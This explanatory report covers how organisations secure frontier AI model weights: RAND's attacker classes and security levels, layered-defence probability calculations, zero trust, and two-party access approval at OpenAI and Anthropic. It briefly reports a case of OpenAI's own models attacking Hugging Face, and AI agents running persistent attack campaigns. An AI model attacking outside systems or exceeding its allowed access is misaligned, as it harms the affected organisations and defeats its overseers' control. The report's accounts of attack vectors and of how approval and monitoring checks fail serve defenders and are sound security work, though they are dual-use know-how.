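# Security design for organisations that hold frontier AI model weights

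## What is being protected, and from whom?

Model-weight security aims to stop an AI model's trained parameters, called weights, from leaving the organisation that holds them without permission. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable of their time, whose developers often keep the weights private and sell access only through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone who takes the weights from the developer's systems without permission, which security engineers call exfiltration, can run the model indefinitely without the developer. Developers therefore guard weights against criminals, foreign intelligence services and their own staff. Some small research organisations face part of the same problem, because developers give them access to unreleased models for testing. Most of the defences come from ordinary computer security, and their designers assume that some attackers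 will get in and some employees will make mistakes.

### Weights, checkpoints and where the copies are

A language model is a very large file of numbers. Training starts with more or less random values and adjusts them, over trillions of words of text, until the model predicts well. The final values are the weights, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A single portable drive can hold that. The download page for a later version, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists one command to install a serving program and a second to start the model. The user needs a very large machine, but no secret information beyond the weights.

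Training runs last weeks or months and hardware fails along the way, so engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which they can resume training. A checkpoint from late in the run may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. A checkpoint from before safety training is in one respect more useful, because it has not been trained to refuse requests, as the public version has.

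Developers copy model weights to many places during training and use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), distinguishes five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public API, and deployment on the premises of another organisation. The training cluster writes checkpoints to storage, and researchers load them to fine-tune the model or run experiments. Every group of servers that answers customers must hold the weights in memory. Many of those servers belong to cloud companies, so security also depends on those companies' buildings and staff. The report lists additional, less secure copies as a separate route of attack. For example, a thief could take the weights from a forgotten copy in an experiment folder even if the developer guards its main store well.

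### Why theft is final

Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. If it does notice, it cannot disable the copy as it could a stolen password by resetting it. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that had leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

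The theft also removes most of the safeguards, as Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explained in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A thief who runs the model independently bypasses the API, where the developer can monitor for misuse, and can train away the model's refusals of dangerous requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that the thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that stolen weights pose similar risks to openly released ones, except that the stolen model may come without any mitigations. The thief also has no reputation or commercial interest that would favour careful use.

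Theft also makes economic sense, because training a model costs far more than running one. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding talent and infrastructure. At the time, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Nevo only partly accepted the objection that a stolen model soon goes out of date, saying that obsolescence matters where countries compete for the best model, but that a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. If the worry is that somebody will use the model to do something terrible, the danger remains even if the developer has a better model a few months later.

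None of this applies to weights that a developer has chosen to publish. There is no value in guarding one copy of Kimi K3.

### The other assets

Weights are the most concentrated asset a lab holds, and in one way the easiest to defend, because moving terabytes of data is slow and leaves traces. Algorithmic secrets lack this protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to these secrets, which it defines as new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It reports that such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others fit into a few sentences that a researcher can remember. Participants in the study's workshop thought that even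 an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. A stolen training method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to train a model, but it can improve every model that thief builds afterwards. Protecting weights should therefore matter most when the main concern is a thief who could not train a comparable model, and protecting methods when it is a well-equipped rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that an organisation may reasonably protect the two to different standards. However, the two cannot be fully separated, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

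Credentials are the passwords, access keys and login tokens that a system uses to identify users. Their value to an attacker depends on what they give access to. They are small and numerous, and people accidentally leave them on laptops and in source code. Unlike stolen weights, stolen credentials can be cancelled within minutes once the organisation knows of the theft, so the danger lies in the period before it finds out.

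Pre-release access lets an outside evaluator use a model, or a model setting, that the public cannot. *Scaling Securely*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release, which makes early access an asset. An evaluator who works through an API holds a credential but no weights, so an intruder who compromises the evaluator cannot steal the model's weights there, and the developer can revoke the access. Until then, the intruder can use capabilities that are unavailable to the public, perhaps with safeguards reduced for testing, and can read whatever the evaluator has written about them.

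### RAND's attackers and levels

Much of the vocabulary for these threats comes from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. It lists 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get closer to the weights, and cites real cases of the great majority being used against digital systems. The vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing it, attacks specific to AI, unusual routes to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chains, and human intelligence, which covers bribery and extortion.

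RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The experts scored each vector for each class from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning up to a 20 percent chance of success and 5 meaning more than 80 percent. The last column below shows the number of vectors that score 2 or higher.

| Class | Comparable to | Budget | Examples | Vectors open, of 38 |
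|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | 10 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 15 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 29 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 37 |
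| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 38 |

The large step is from OC2 to OC3, where the number of open attack vectors almost doubles. The attacker's budget also grows a hundredfold, and OC3 includes people who already work for the organisation.

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Safeguards against a given attack vector generally start at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that vector.

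- SL1 should stop amateurs (OC1), with standard commercial products, multifactor login and access logs.
- SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals (OC2), by applying good industry practice everywhere and keeping the weights only on servers, never on staff devices.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3), by cutting down the number of people with access and letting them reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.
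- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4), with critical protections built into hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave.
- SL5 is for the highest-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5), and keeps the weights, except in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world.

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. By August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* described data centres for running models under very strict isolation and judged that developers could build them with proven technologies if they accepted limited connectivity and fixed software.

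The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The percentage scores are also pooled judgement rather than measurements, and they assume the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but they have become common reference points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety policy that assigns numbered security levels to dangerous capabilities and compares attackers with "RAND OC3 groups". The policy sets level 2 for a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, partly because the people who would gain most from such help are unlikely to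 be as good as those groups at stealing weights.

### What a criminal syndicate can and cannot do

Any company with valuable weights has to expect OC3 attacks. Thirteen of the 38 vectors score 4 or 5 for this class, which means the odds are well above even. The two that score 5 are social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) and expanding a small foothold into wider privileges. Those that score 4 include bribery and extortion, tampering with software or equipment that the company uses, finding a zero-day (a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about), and planting a portable device. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

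Six vectors score 3, or roughly even odds. They include badly configured systems, stray copies of the weights and physical access to a sensitive machine. Ten more score 2, including wiretaps and access to a network with no outside connection.

The remaining nine vectors score 1. RAND's text gives the number of vectors that only OC4 and OC5 can use as eight, but its table shows nine. A syndicate will probably not plant a backdoor in a widely used security product, reconstruct data from a machine's electromagnetic emissions, get its own candidate hired, or break into the data centre by armed force. The experts estimate that OC5 has a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding at an armed break-in and a more than 80 percent chance of getting a candidate hired.

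The scores overstate what any single OC3 attacker can do. Each score reflects the member of the class who is best at that attack, and the class includes both hackers with money and tools but no access and employees with access but few tools. A defender still needs to cover the whole range because it cannot know which kind of attacker it will face.

Parts of this account are also out of date. The experts expected the AI-specific scores to change quickly, and gave an OC3 attacker a 2 for distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation. The attacker classes are also based on human teams and budgets, so they have no obvious place for an AI system that attacks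 by itself. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes such a case, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which the company's own models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### Four principles of defence

*Least privilege* means giving each person and program only the access that its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. An engineer who repairs the billing system, for example, does not need to read the weights. Nevo uses a calculation to show why limiting access matters even with trusted staff. Suppose that 50 employees can each copy the weights, and the company is 98 percent sure that each one will not leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or a little over a third.

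*Layered defence*, also called defence in depth, means arranging several safeguards so that the failure of one does not expose the asset. An attacker with a one-in-five chance of defeating each layer has a 4 percent chance of defeating two layers and a 0.16 percent chance of defeating four, but only if the layers fail independently. If one administrator can switch off all four, they protect against that administrator no better than a single safeguard would. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The layers must also cover every route to the asset, because even heavy spending on defences against malicious code does not secure an unlocked server room.

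*Segmentation* means dividing networks and systems into parts and controlling the connections between them. Intruders usually start by compromising a laptop or a mail account and then spread towards the machine they want, which security engineers call lateral movement. In an undivided network, a compromised laptop may be able to contact the servers that hold the weights directly. Segmentation forces the intruder to go through a controlled connection, where the organisation can check, refuse and record the attempt.

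To *assume breach* is to design a system on the premise that an attacker controls, or will control, some part of it. RAND requires a version of this from SL3 upwards. Defenders must assume that attackers have access or abilities the defenders did not expect, because the attackers are insiders, hold zero-days, or have studied the system for longer than its builders. The designer picks a laptop, an account or an employee, supposes that the attacker already controls it, and works out what the attacker would still have to do to reach the weights.

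## Why plan for attackers who are already inside?

Organisations assume breach, meaning they plan for attackers who are already inside, because they cannot count on keeping every intruder out. Designers have been trying to build large systems with no way in since the 1960s, and attackers keep finding one. The case for assuming breach also rests on calculating how much protection several imperfect barriers can give together and what weakens that protection.

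### From 1975 to zero trust

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, was about shared computers, and the attackers it considered were already inside, with accounts and the right to run programs. Testers had tried to break into many such systems, and in every case an ordinary user could write a program to obtain information without permission, even where the designers had made security an important aim. Saltzer and Schroeder blamed the negative form of the requirement, which is that a system must prevent every unauthorised act. A designer can show that a system does something by running it, but to show that it meets this requirement, the designer has to rule out paths nobody has thought of.

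They knew of no complete method for building large systems without flaws, so they offered eight design principles drawn from experience. Levchenko (2017) was still teaching from their original pages four decades later, in the university lecture *Principles*. One of the eight is least privilege, which they justified mainly as a way to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Another, separation of privilege, calls for two keys held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Once the keys are apart, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Two-party authorisation applies the same idea in software by requiring a second person to approve a sensitive action.

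Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a rule usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden users lets somebody in and may never be noticed in normal use. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, and being sceptical of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check.

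Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Organisations had instead focused on the perimeter, checking people at the edge of the internal network and then giving them access to a broad range of systems inside it. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe the resulting unauthorised lateral movement as one of the biggest challenges for federal agencies. Remote work and cloud services then left many organisations with no single perimeter to defend.

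Several groups had been working on an alternative to perimeter security. The US Defense Department's "black core" strategy shifted the focus from the perimeter to securing individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, publicised the case against trusting a machine because of its location on the network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust". NIST's 2020 definition describes zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised".

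In NIST's model, a gateway called a policy enforcement point stands in front of each resource. A policy engine decides whether to allow each request, based on the user's identity, the device's condition, the time and any unusual behaviour. The gateway then opens or refuses the connection, and can close it later if the decision changes. Rose and colleagues compare the older arrangement to an airport, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint shares the boarding area and is trusted equally. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource, so that the area behind it is small.

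Much of NIST's zero trust model extends Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of complete mediation from one machine to a whole organisation. It adds the assumption that an attacker is present, checks on the device as well as the user, and continuous data collection to improve later decisions. It is laxer on one point, because it grants access by the session and accepts a check made "sometime recently". NIST also concedes that few organisations will follow all seven of its tenets in pure form, and expects most to combine zero trust with perimeter defence.

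AI developers have adopted all of these older security principles, at least on paper. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from the developers' industry body, recommends least privilege, approval by two or more administrators for critical tasks, and zero trust. It also keeps network controls, but only alongside checks on identity and device.

### How intruders get in, and how long they stay

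Two annual reports give the best general picture of current break-ins. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on investigations that Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, carried out in 2025. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Hylender, Langlois and colleagues, 2026), published by the telecoms company Verizon, analyses more than 22,000 breaches from the year to October 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors.

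Mandiant and Verizon both found exploited software flaws to be the most common way in, at 32 percent and 31 percent respectively. Their other figures differ, partly because they use different categories. Mandiant attributes 11 percent of cases to voice phishing, in which the attacker persuades a victim by telephone, and 6 percent to email phishing. Another 10 percent began with access that an earlier intruder had already gained, and 9 percent with stolen credentials, according to SecurityWeek. Verizon puts phishing at 16 percent and credential abuse at 13 percent, but these figures cover only how breaches began. Hylender and colleagues found credential abuse at some stage in 39 percent of breaches, more than any other method they tracked.

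Faster patching would help, but it cannot close the main route. Organisations in the Verizon data fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, and took a median of 43 days to do so. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting arm (Kutscher, 2026), estimates that attackers began exploiting flaws a mean of seven days before the patch came out.

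In Mandiant's investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, went undetected for an average of 393 days. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days cannot work out how such an intruder got in. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of investigations. In the rest, they were told by an outsider (34 percent) or by the attacker (14 percent).

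Criminals who specialise in breaking into systems now pass their access on almost immediately. The median time before a second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. No analyst will get to an alert within 22 seconds, so any defence meant to slow the second group has to be in place beforehand.

These data cover only some of the attacks that succeed. In an appendix to the Verizon report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue explains that an attack is included only if it succeeded, somebody noticed it, and a good enough record of it reached a contributor. Hylender and colleagues add that classified breaches are less likely to enter their data and that ransomware may be overrepresented. Mandiant sees only the cases it investigates, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that Mandiant's percentages for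 how attackers got in cover only investigations that could identify the entry method.

The median dwell times are probably underestimates, because they exclude intruders who haven't been found. They also combine quiet thieves with extortionists, who have to reveal themselves to get paid and who alerted the victim in 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases. Someone who copies model weights has every reason to stay hidden, so for a lab that holds them, 122 days is a better guide than 14, though neither report separates AI developers from other technology companies.

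### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an intruder has to get past three layers of security to reach the weights, each layer stops 90 percent of attempts, and the layers fail independently. The chance of getting through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. A single layer would have to stop 99.9 percent of attempts to do as well.

Now add a 5 percent chance that one shared weakness opens all three layers at once. An administrator's credential that controls all of them would do it. The chance of getting through becomes

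0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1 percent. That is some fifty times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the credential.

| Design | Chance that an attempt gets through |
|---|---|
| Three layers, nothing shared | 0.1% |
| Three layers, 5% chance of a shared weakness | 5.1% |
| Five layers, same shared weakness | 5.0% |
| Three layers, shared weakness cut to 0.5% | 0.6% |

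Adding two layers here barely reduces the risk, while protecting the one credential cuts it by nearly 90%. Layers therefore have to fail for different reasons. A designer can test for this by asking whether any one account, supplier, piece of software or person could disable two layers at once.

Shared weaknesses of this sort are common in practice. Mandiant describes attackers who take over the identity system, which decides who may log in to everything else, and create administrator accounts that bypass multifactor login. Others attack the hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine, and lock all of those servers at once. Hylender and colleagues report, from maps of organisations' permissions, that in 16 percent of the organisations an intruder with a low-level account had at least an 80 percent chance of taking over a key administrator account or piece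 of infrastructure. By comparison, the 5 percent in the example is an assumption that favours the defender.

Repetition can also make an attacker likely to succeed even when each attempt will probably fail. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. The attacker reaches even odds after 693 attempts, which take almost two years at one a day but less than twelve hours at one a minute. In another appendix to the Verizon report, the US Secret Service warns of AI agents that run persistent campaigns without tiring and adapt as they go. It gives no data, but the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a later example.

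Nearly all cheap attempts fail, and each failure gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker. Suppose the defender notices only one failure in a hundred, but then shuts the attacker out for good. Each attempt ends in success (0.1 percent), a noticed failure (about 1 percent), or an unnoticed failure, after which the attacker tries again. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is therefore 0.1 divided by 1.1, or about 9 percent, even with unlimited attempts.

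Which layers the defender watches also matters. Of 1,000 attempts, on average 900 fail at the first layer, 90 at the second and 9 at the third. A defender who ignores the first layer but notices half of the failures at the other two reduces the attacker's chance of success to about 2 percent. The inner layers are also easier to watch consistently, because they should not receive the constant random probing that reaches the outermost layer of anything connected to the internet. The calculation assumes that an attacker who has been shut out cannot return under another identity, but a well-funded attacker often can.

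### Objections to the argument

Every layer is also more software, with its own faults and administrators. Saltzer and Schroeder put economy of mechanism first on their list of design principles because people can inspect a small, simple design line by line, and ordinary use will not reveal the flaws that inspection misses. Attackers do turn protective equipment against its owners. Kutscher reports that espionage groups deliberately target virtual private network devices and routers, which usually cannot run the software that would detect an intruder. NIST's policy engine is also a concentrated target, and Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to a zero trust design.

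A fourth layer that stops 90 percent of attempts would reduce the 0.1 percent in the first example to 0.01 percent. But if the new layer has more than about a 0.09 percent chance of giving the attacker control of the other three, it does more harm than good. Few products that run with administrator rights on every machine could meet that standard. A layer with no control over the others, such as a physical limit on the speed of an outgoing cable, does not carry this risk. The objection therefore applies much more to privileged security tools than to layering in general.

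The 63 percent figure also assumes that attempts are independent, which they are not. Suppose an exploit works only if a machine has a particular flaw, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that it does. Sending the same exploit 1,000 times leaves the overall chance of success at 0.1 percent. Dependence can also help the attacker. If exactly one of 1,000 possible approaches works and the attacker never repeats a failed one, success by the thousandth attempt is certain. Real campaigns fall somewhere between these cases, and an attacker who learns from each failure is closer to the second. The 63 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast, but it is still a fair warning against assuming that a 0.1 percent chance per attempt is safe.

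The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows the probabilities. No lab has published measurements to support figures such as 90 percent for a layer or 5 percent for a shared credential. The breach reports cannot provide them, because they count successful attacks and leave out the failed attempts needed to calculate a rate. RAND's scores are expert judgements rather than measurements.

The chance of a break-in is always at least as high as the chance that a shared weakness defeats every layer. It therefore makes sense to look for shared weaknesses before buying another layer, even for an organisation that cannot estimate either probability. RAND's requirements, which rise to eight layers at SL5, may be sensible, but this kind of calculation cannot confirm that they call for enough layers until somebody measures how often real layers fail, and how often they fail together.

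## How is access to the weights limited to those who need it?

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer wants to know why a new model does badly on trick questions. She needs to run the questions through a checkpoint from late in training and record what happens inside the model, but she does not need her own copy of the checkpoint. A good access system lets her run the experiment for a few hours without giving her, or anybody who has taken over her account, a way to copy the weights to somewhere else.

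Two developers have published designs that cover most of the route her request would take. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the supercomputers the company uses to train its models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's own standard. When Anthropic announced it, the company counted more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

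### Logging in from an approved laptop

A researcher logs in with a hardware security key, a small device that she plugs in and touches. The login site sends a random number, and the key signs it with a secret that never leaves the device. The signature also covers the site's web address, so the real site will reject a signature made on a fake login page. Anthropic lists keys of this kind among ten notable controls in its risk report of February 2026, and OpenAI gives its staff hardware keys, according to IT Brief. Hardware keys defeat phishing by email and by telephone, because there is no code for the victim to read out. They do not help if an attacker persuades the help desk to register a new key, or if malware copies her session token after she logs in, since her browser presents that token in place of a fresh login.

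Checks on the device and the network make stolen tokens harder to use. Anthropic lets only approved, company-managed devices log in to systems that contain weights, and it rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved networks. A stolen token should therefore be useless on the attacker's own computer. Users of privileged cloud accounts also have to log in again every hour. OpenAI uses Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, to detect unusual logins and adjust its checks to the risk. None of this stops an attacker who works through a researcher's own laptop, because the requests then come from an approved device on an approved network.

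Software allowlisting makes the laptop harder to take over by blocking any program that the company has not approved. The computer typically checks the program's digital fingerprint or its publisher's signature against a list. Anthropic says only that allowlisting, together with software that watches for suspicious behaviour, blocks "less sophisticated malware". Researchers' laptops are hard to protect this way because researchers need the programming language Python for their work, and an approved copy of Python will also run an attacker's scripts. Allowlisting works better on machines that do one fixed job, such as servers that only run models.

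### The request and the second person

By default, a researcher cannot read any checkpoint. In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* set out the principle that nobody should have permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs to use them asks a coworker for temporary access and gives a reason. Anthropic thought even new labs without a large company's resources could work this way.

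At OpenAI, an employee requests access through an internal service called AccessManager. She searches for the storage she needs, and a language model (GPT-4, in 2024) suggests specific roles that would give her access, so that she does not request a broad role for convenience. Each resource has a policy that determines who can approve access. Storage that contains weights requires approval from more than one party, and the permission expires unless she renews it.

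Permissions that expire give less protection against a patient intruder. Suppose 50 researchers each need the weights for one eight-hour day a month. If they all have permanent access, an intruder can use any of the 50 accounts at any time. If permissions expire after eight hours, an average of about 0.5 accounts can reach the weights at any moment. But espionage intrusions in Mandiant's investigations went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. An intruder who keeps access to one researcher's laptop for that long will be there for about four of her approved sessions.

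A colleague then reviews the researcher's request. Anthropic's system requires the researcher to use a physical key and write a justification, and a second person must authorise the request when she makes it. An attacker who controls only her account cannot gain access without deceiving the colleague. The colleague may also catch an honest mistake, such as a request for the wrong checkpoint.

Requiring a second person's approval offers much less protection against the researcher herself, because she has a real need for access and any sensible colleague would approve it. Anthropic's definitions reflect this. ASL-3 covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. The standard is therefore meant to stop a criminal who steals the researcher's account, but not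 the researcher herself. Anthropic (2026), a log of changes to the policy, dates this exclusion to May 2025, the month the company activated ASL-3. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

### Running the job without handing over the file

Ideally, approval grants access to the weights to a job and never to a person. The researcher submits her code and names the checkpoint. A scheduling system starts a job with its own identity, which can read only that checkpoint and write only to one results folder. The job loads the weights into the server's memory, runs the questions through the model and saves the measurements for her to read.

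Anthropic planned in October 2024 to give researchers tools "without direct access to model weights". OpenAI describes its controls on computing jobs in more detail. Its scheduling software, Kubernetes, limits each job according to its role, and a check at launch restricts the job's privileges and network access. For some higher-risk tasks, a program called gVisor adds another barrier between the job and the machine. A private link connects the storage to the research environment, which reduces the storage's exposure to the internet. OpenAI also describes approving access to the storage that contains the weights, but neither company's account makes clear whether an approved researcher can then read the raw files.

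An interface that runs researchers' jobs without giving them direct access to the weight files prevents the simplest theft, an ordinary copy command, and keeps stray copies out of experiment folders. It is weaker when researchers write the job's code, because code that can read the weights can also write them into the results folder, disguised as measurements. Designers can instead offer a fixed set of operations, such as running prompts and returning the answers, but much research will need operations outside that set. If researchers run their own code, designers have to cap the size of the results, which is a small-scale limit on outgoing data.

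Approval rules for access to the weights do not control who can use the model through an API. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an API key through a security flaw and ran models for purposes outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the key gave access to for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. API keys therefore need their own narrow limits and expiry dates.

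Each job should leave a log entry with the requester, the reason, the approver, the checkpoint, the code version and the amount of data returned. The log can help someone detect, though not prevent, a job that reads a checkpoint without a matching approval, provided that the people who request, approve and administer access cannot edit it. Anthropic points out that two-party authorisation makes monitoring easier because it reduces the amount of access to monitor.

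The permission expires after a few hours. A token stolen after that gives no access, although expiry cannot bring back data that has already left. Expiry can also fail without anyone noticing. If the storage checks permission only when a job first connects, a job that starts a minute before the deadline may keep reading for days. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of shortcut under the principle of complete mediation. The job's own credential should expire with the researcher's permission, and the system should stop the job unless somebody renews the permission.

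### Where two-party authorisation fails

A colleague who gets twenty legitimate access requests a day from people he knows will soon approve them without reading them. If he would approve 95 percent of bad requests, a thief with a researcher's account has a 95 percent chance of getting in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem in another part of the company's work. Automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

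The best way to get approvers to read access requests carefully is probably to send them fewer, by letting software grant the harmless ones. The approval screen can also highlight anything unusual, such as a researcher's first request for a particular checkpoint. A security team can check how carefully approvers read by occasionally sending a test request that they should refuse.

*Collusion.* Nevo's example of 50 employees, each 98 percent certain not to leak the weights, gives a rough idea of the value of a second person against dishonest staff. If their decisions are independent, the chance that the group contains enough dishonest people for a theft is:

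| | 50 people with access | 10 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| One person can act alone | 64% | 18% |
| Two people must cooperate | 26% | 1.6% |

Either change helps, but making both helps far more. The figures in the lower row may be too high, because two dishonest employees would still have to find each other, or too low, because a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee can try to recruit that person's friend.

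The system can thwart most colluding pairs of requester and approver by choosing the approver itself at random. With 49 possible approvers, it will pick the accomplice about 2 percent of the time. A determined pair could withdraw and resubmit the request until the system picks the accomplice, with even odds of success within 34 tries, so repeated withdrawals should raise an alert. But a randomly chosen approver may not understand the experiment, and is then likely to approve the request without proper scrutiny. Choosing from people outside the requester's team who know the field is a reasonable compromise.

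Organisations keep emergency accounts that bypass the normal access rules, so that someone can repair the approval system when it breaks down. An attacker who gets into one of these accounts needs nobody's approval. The usual precautions are to split the credential between two people, alert several others whenever anyone uses it, and replace it afterwards. Organisations can also let the account repair the approval system but not read the storage that holds the weights, because an engineer in an emergency usually needs to restart something and hardly ever needs to read a checkpoint.

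OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge exceptions, though neither OpenAI's 2024 account nor Anthropic's 2025 report describes emergency accounts. OpenAI considers some exceptions vital to research and adds other controls to compensate. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks.

*Administrators of the approval system.* Software enforces the rule that two people must agree, so anyone who can edit the list of approvers, or create an account and add it to the list, can supply their own second person. The defence is change management, which applies the two-person rule to the code and settings of the security system. OpenAI requires approval from more than one party before code enters the version it deploys. It also restricts who can start the automated systems that build and install that code, because those systems hold secrets. The systems reapply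 the expected settings, usually several times a day, so a manual change should not last long. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes, a cryptographic signature on each change to show who made it, and a designated team to own each critical part of the code.

Administrators of the cloud account may be able to bypass these controls and open the storage directly. The problem grows with the number of clouds. OpenAI's 2024 design ran on Microsoft's Azure, but its undated job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes a team that protects weights across several cloud environments. One remedy is to encrypt the weights and give control of the decryption key to people who do not administer the storage, so that neither group can read the weights alone.

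### What the developers have changed since

Anthropic and OpenAI were still removing permanent access three years after Anthropic described a system in which nobody has it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems that contain weights or customer data. This was part of a company-wide effort that began in April, for which Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's internal services now also have to verify each other's identity before they communicate. In the same month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed fewer standing privileges and the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services among the changes to its research environment. OpenAI applies its strictest rules to work with its Astra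 models and to all cyber-related work, and many of those jobs remained paused until they could meet the rules.

Neither company said how many accounts still have permanent access, so outsiders cannot tell how close either is to the 2023 design. Anthropic partly redacted a footnote to its February 2026 description of two-party authorisation. According to a blog post on the next edition, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic listed the same ten controls but redacted caveats on six without identifying which.

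The October 2026 version of Anthropic's safety roadmap also includes a plan relevant to the insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out. By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

### Agents that borrow staff credentials

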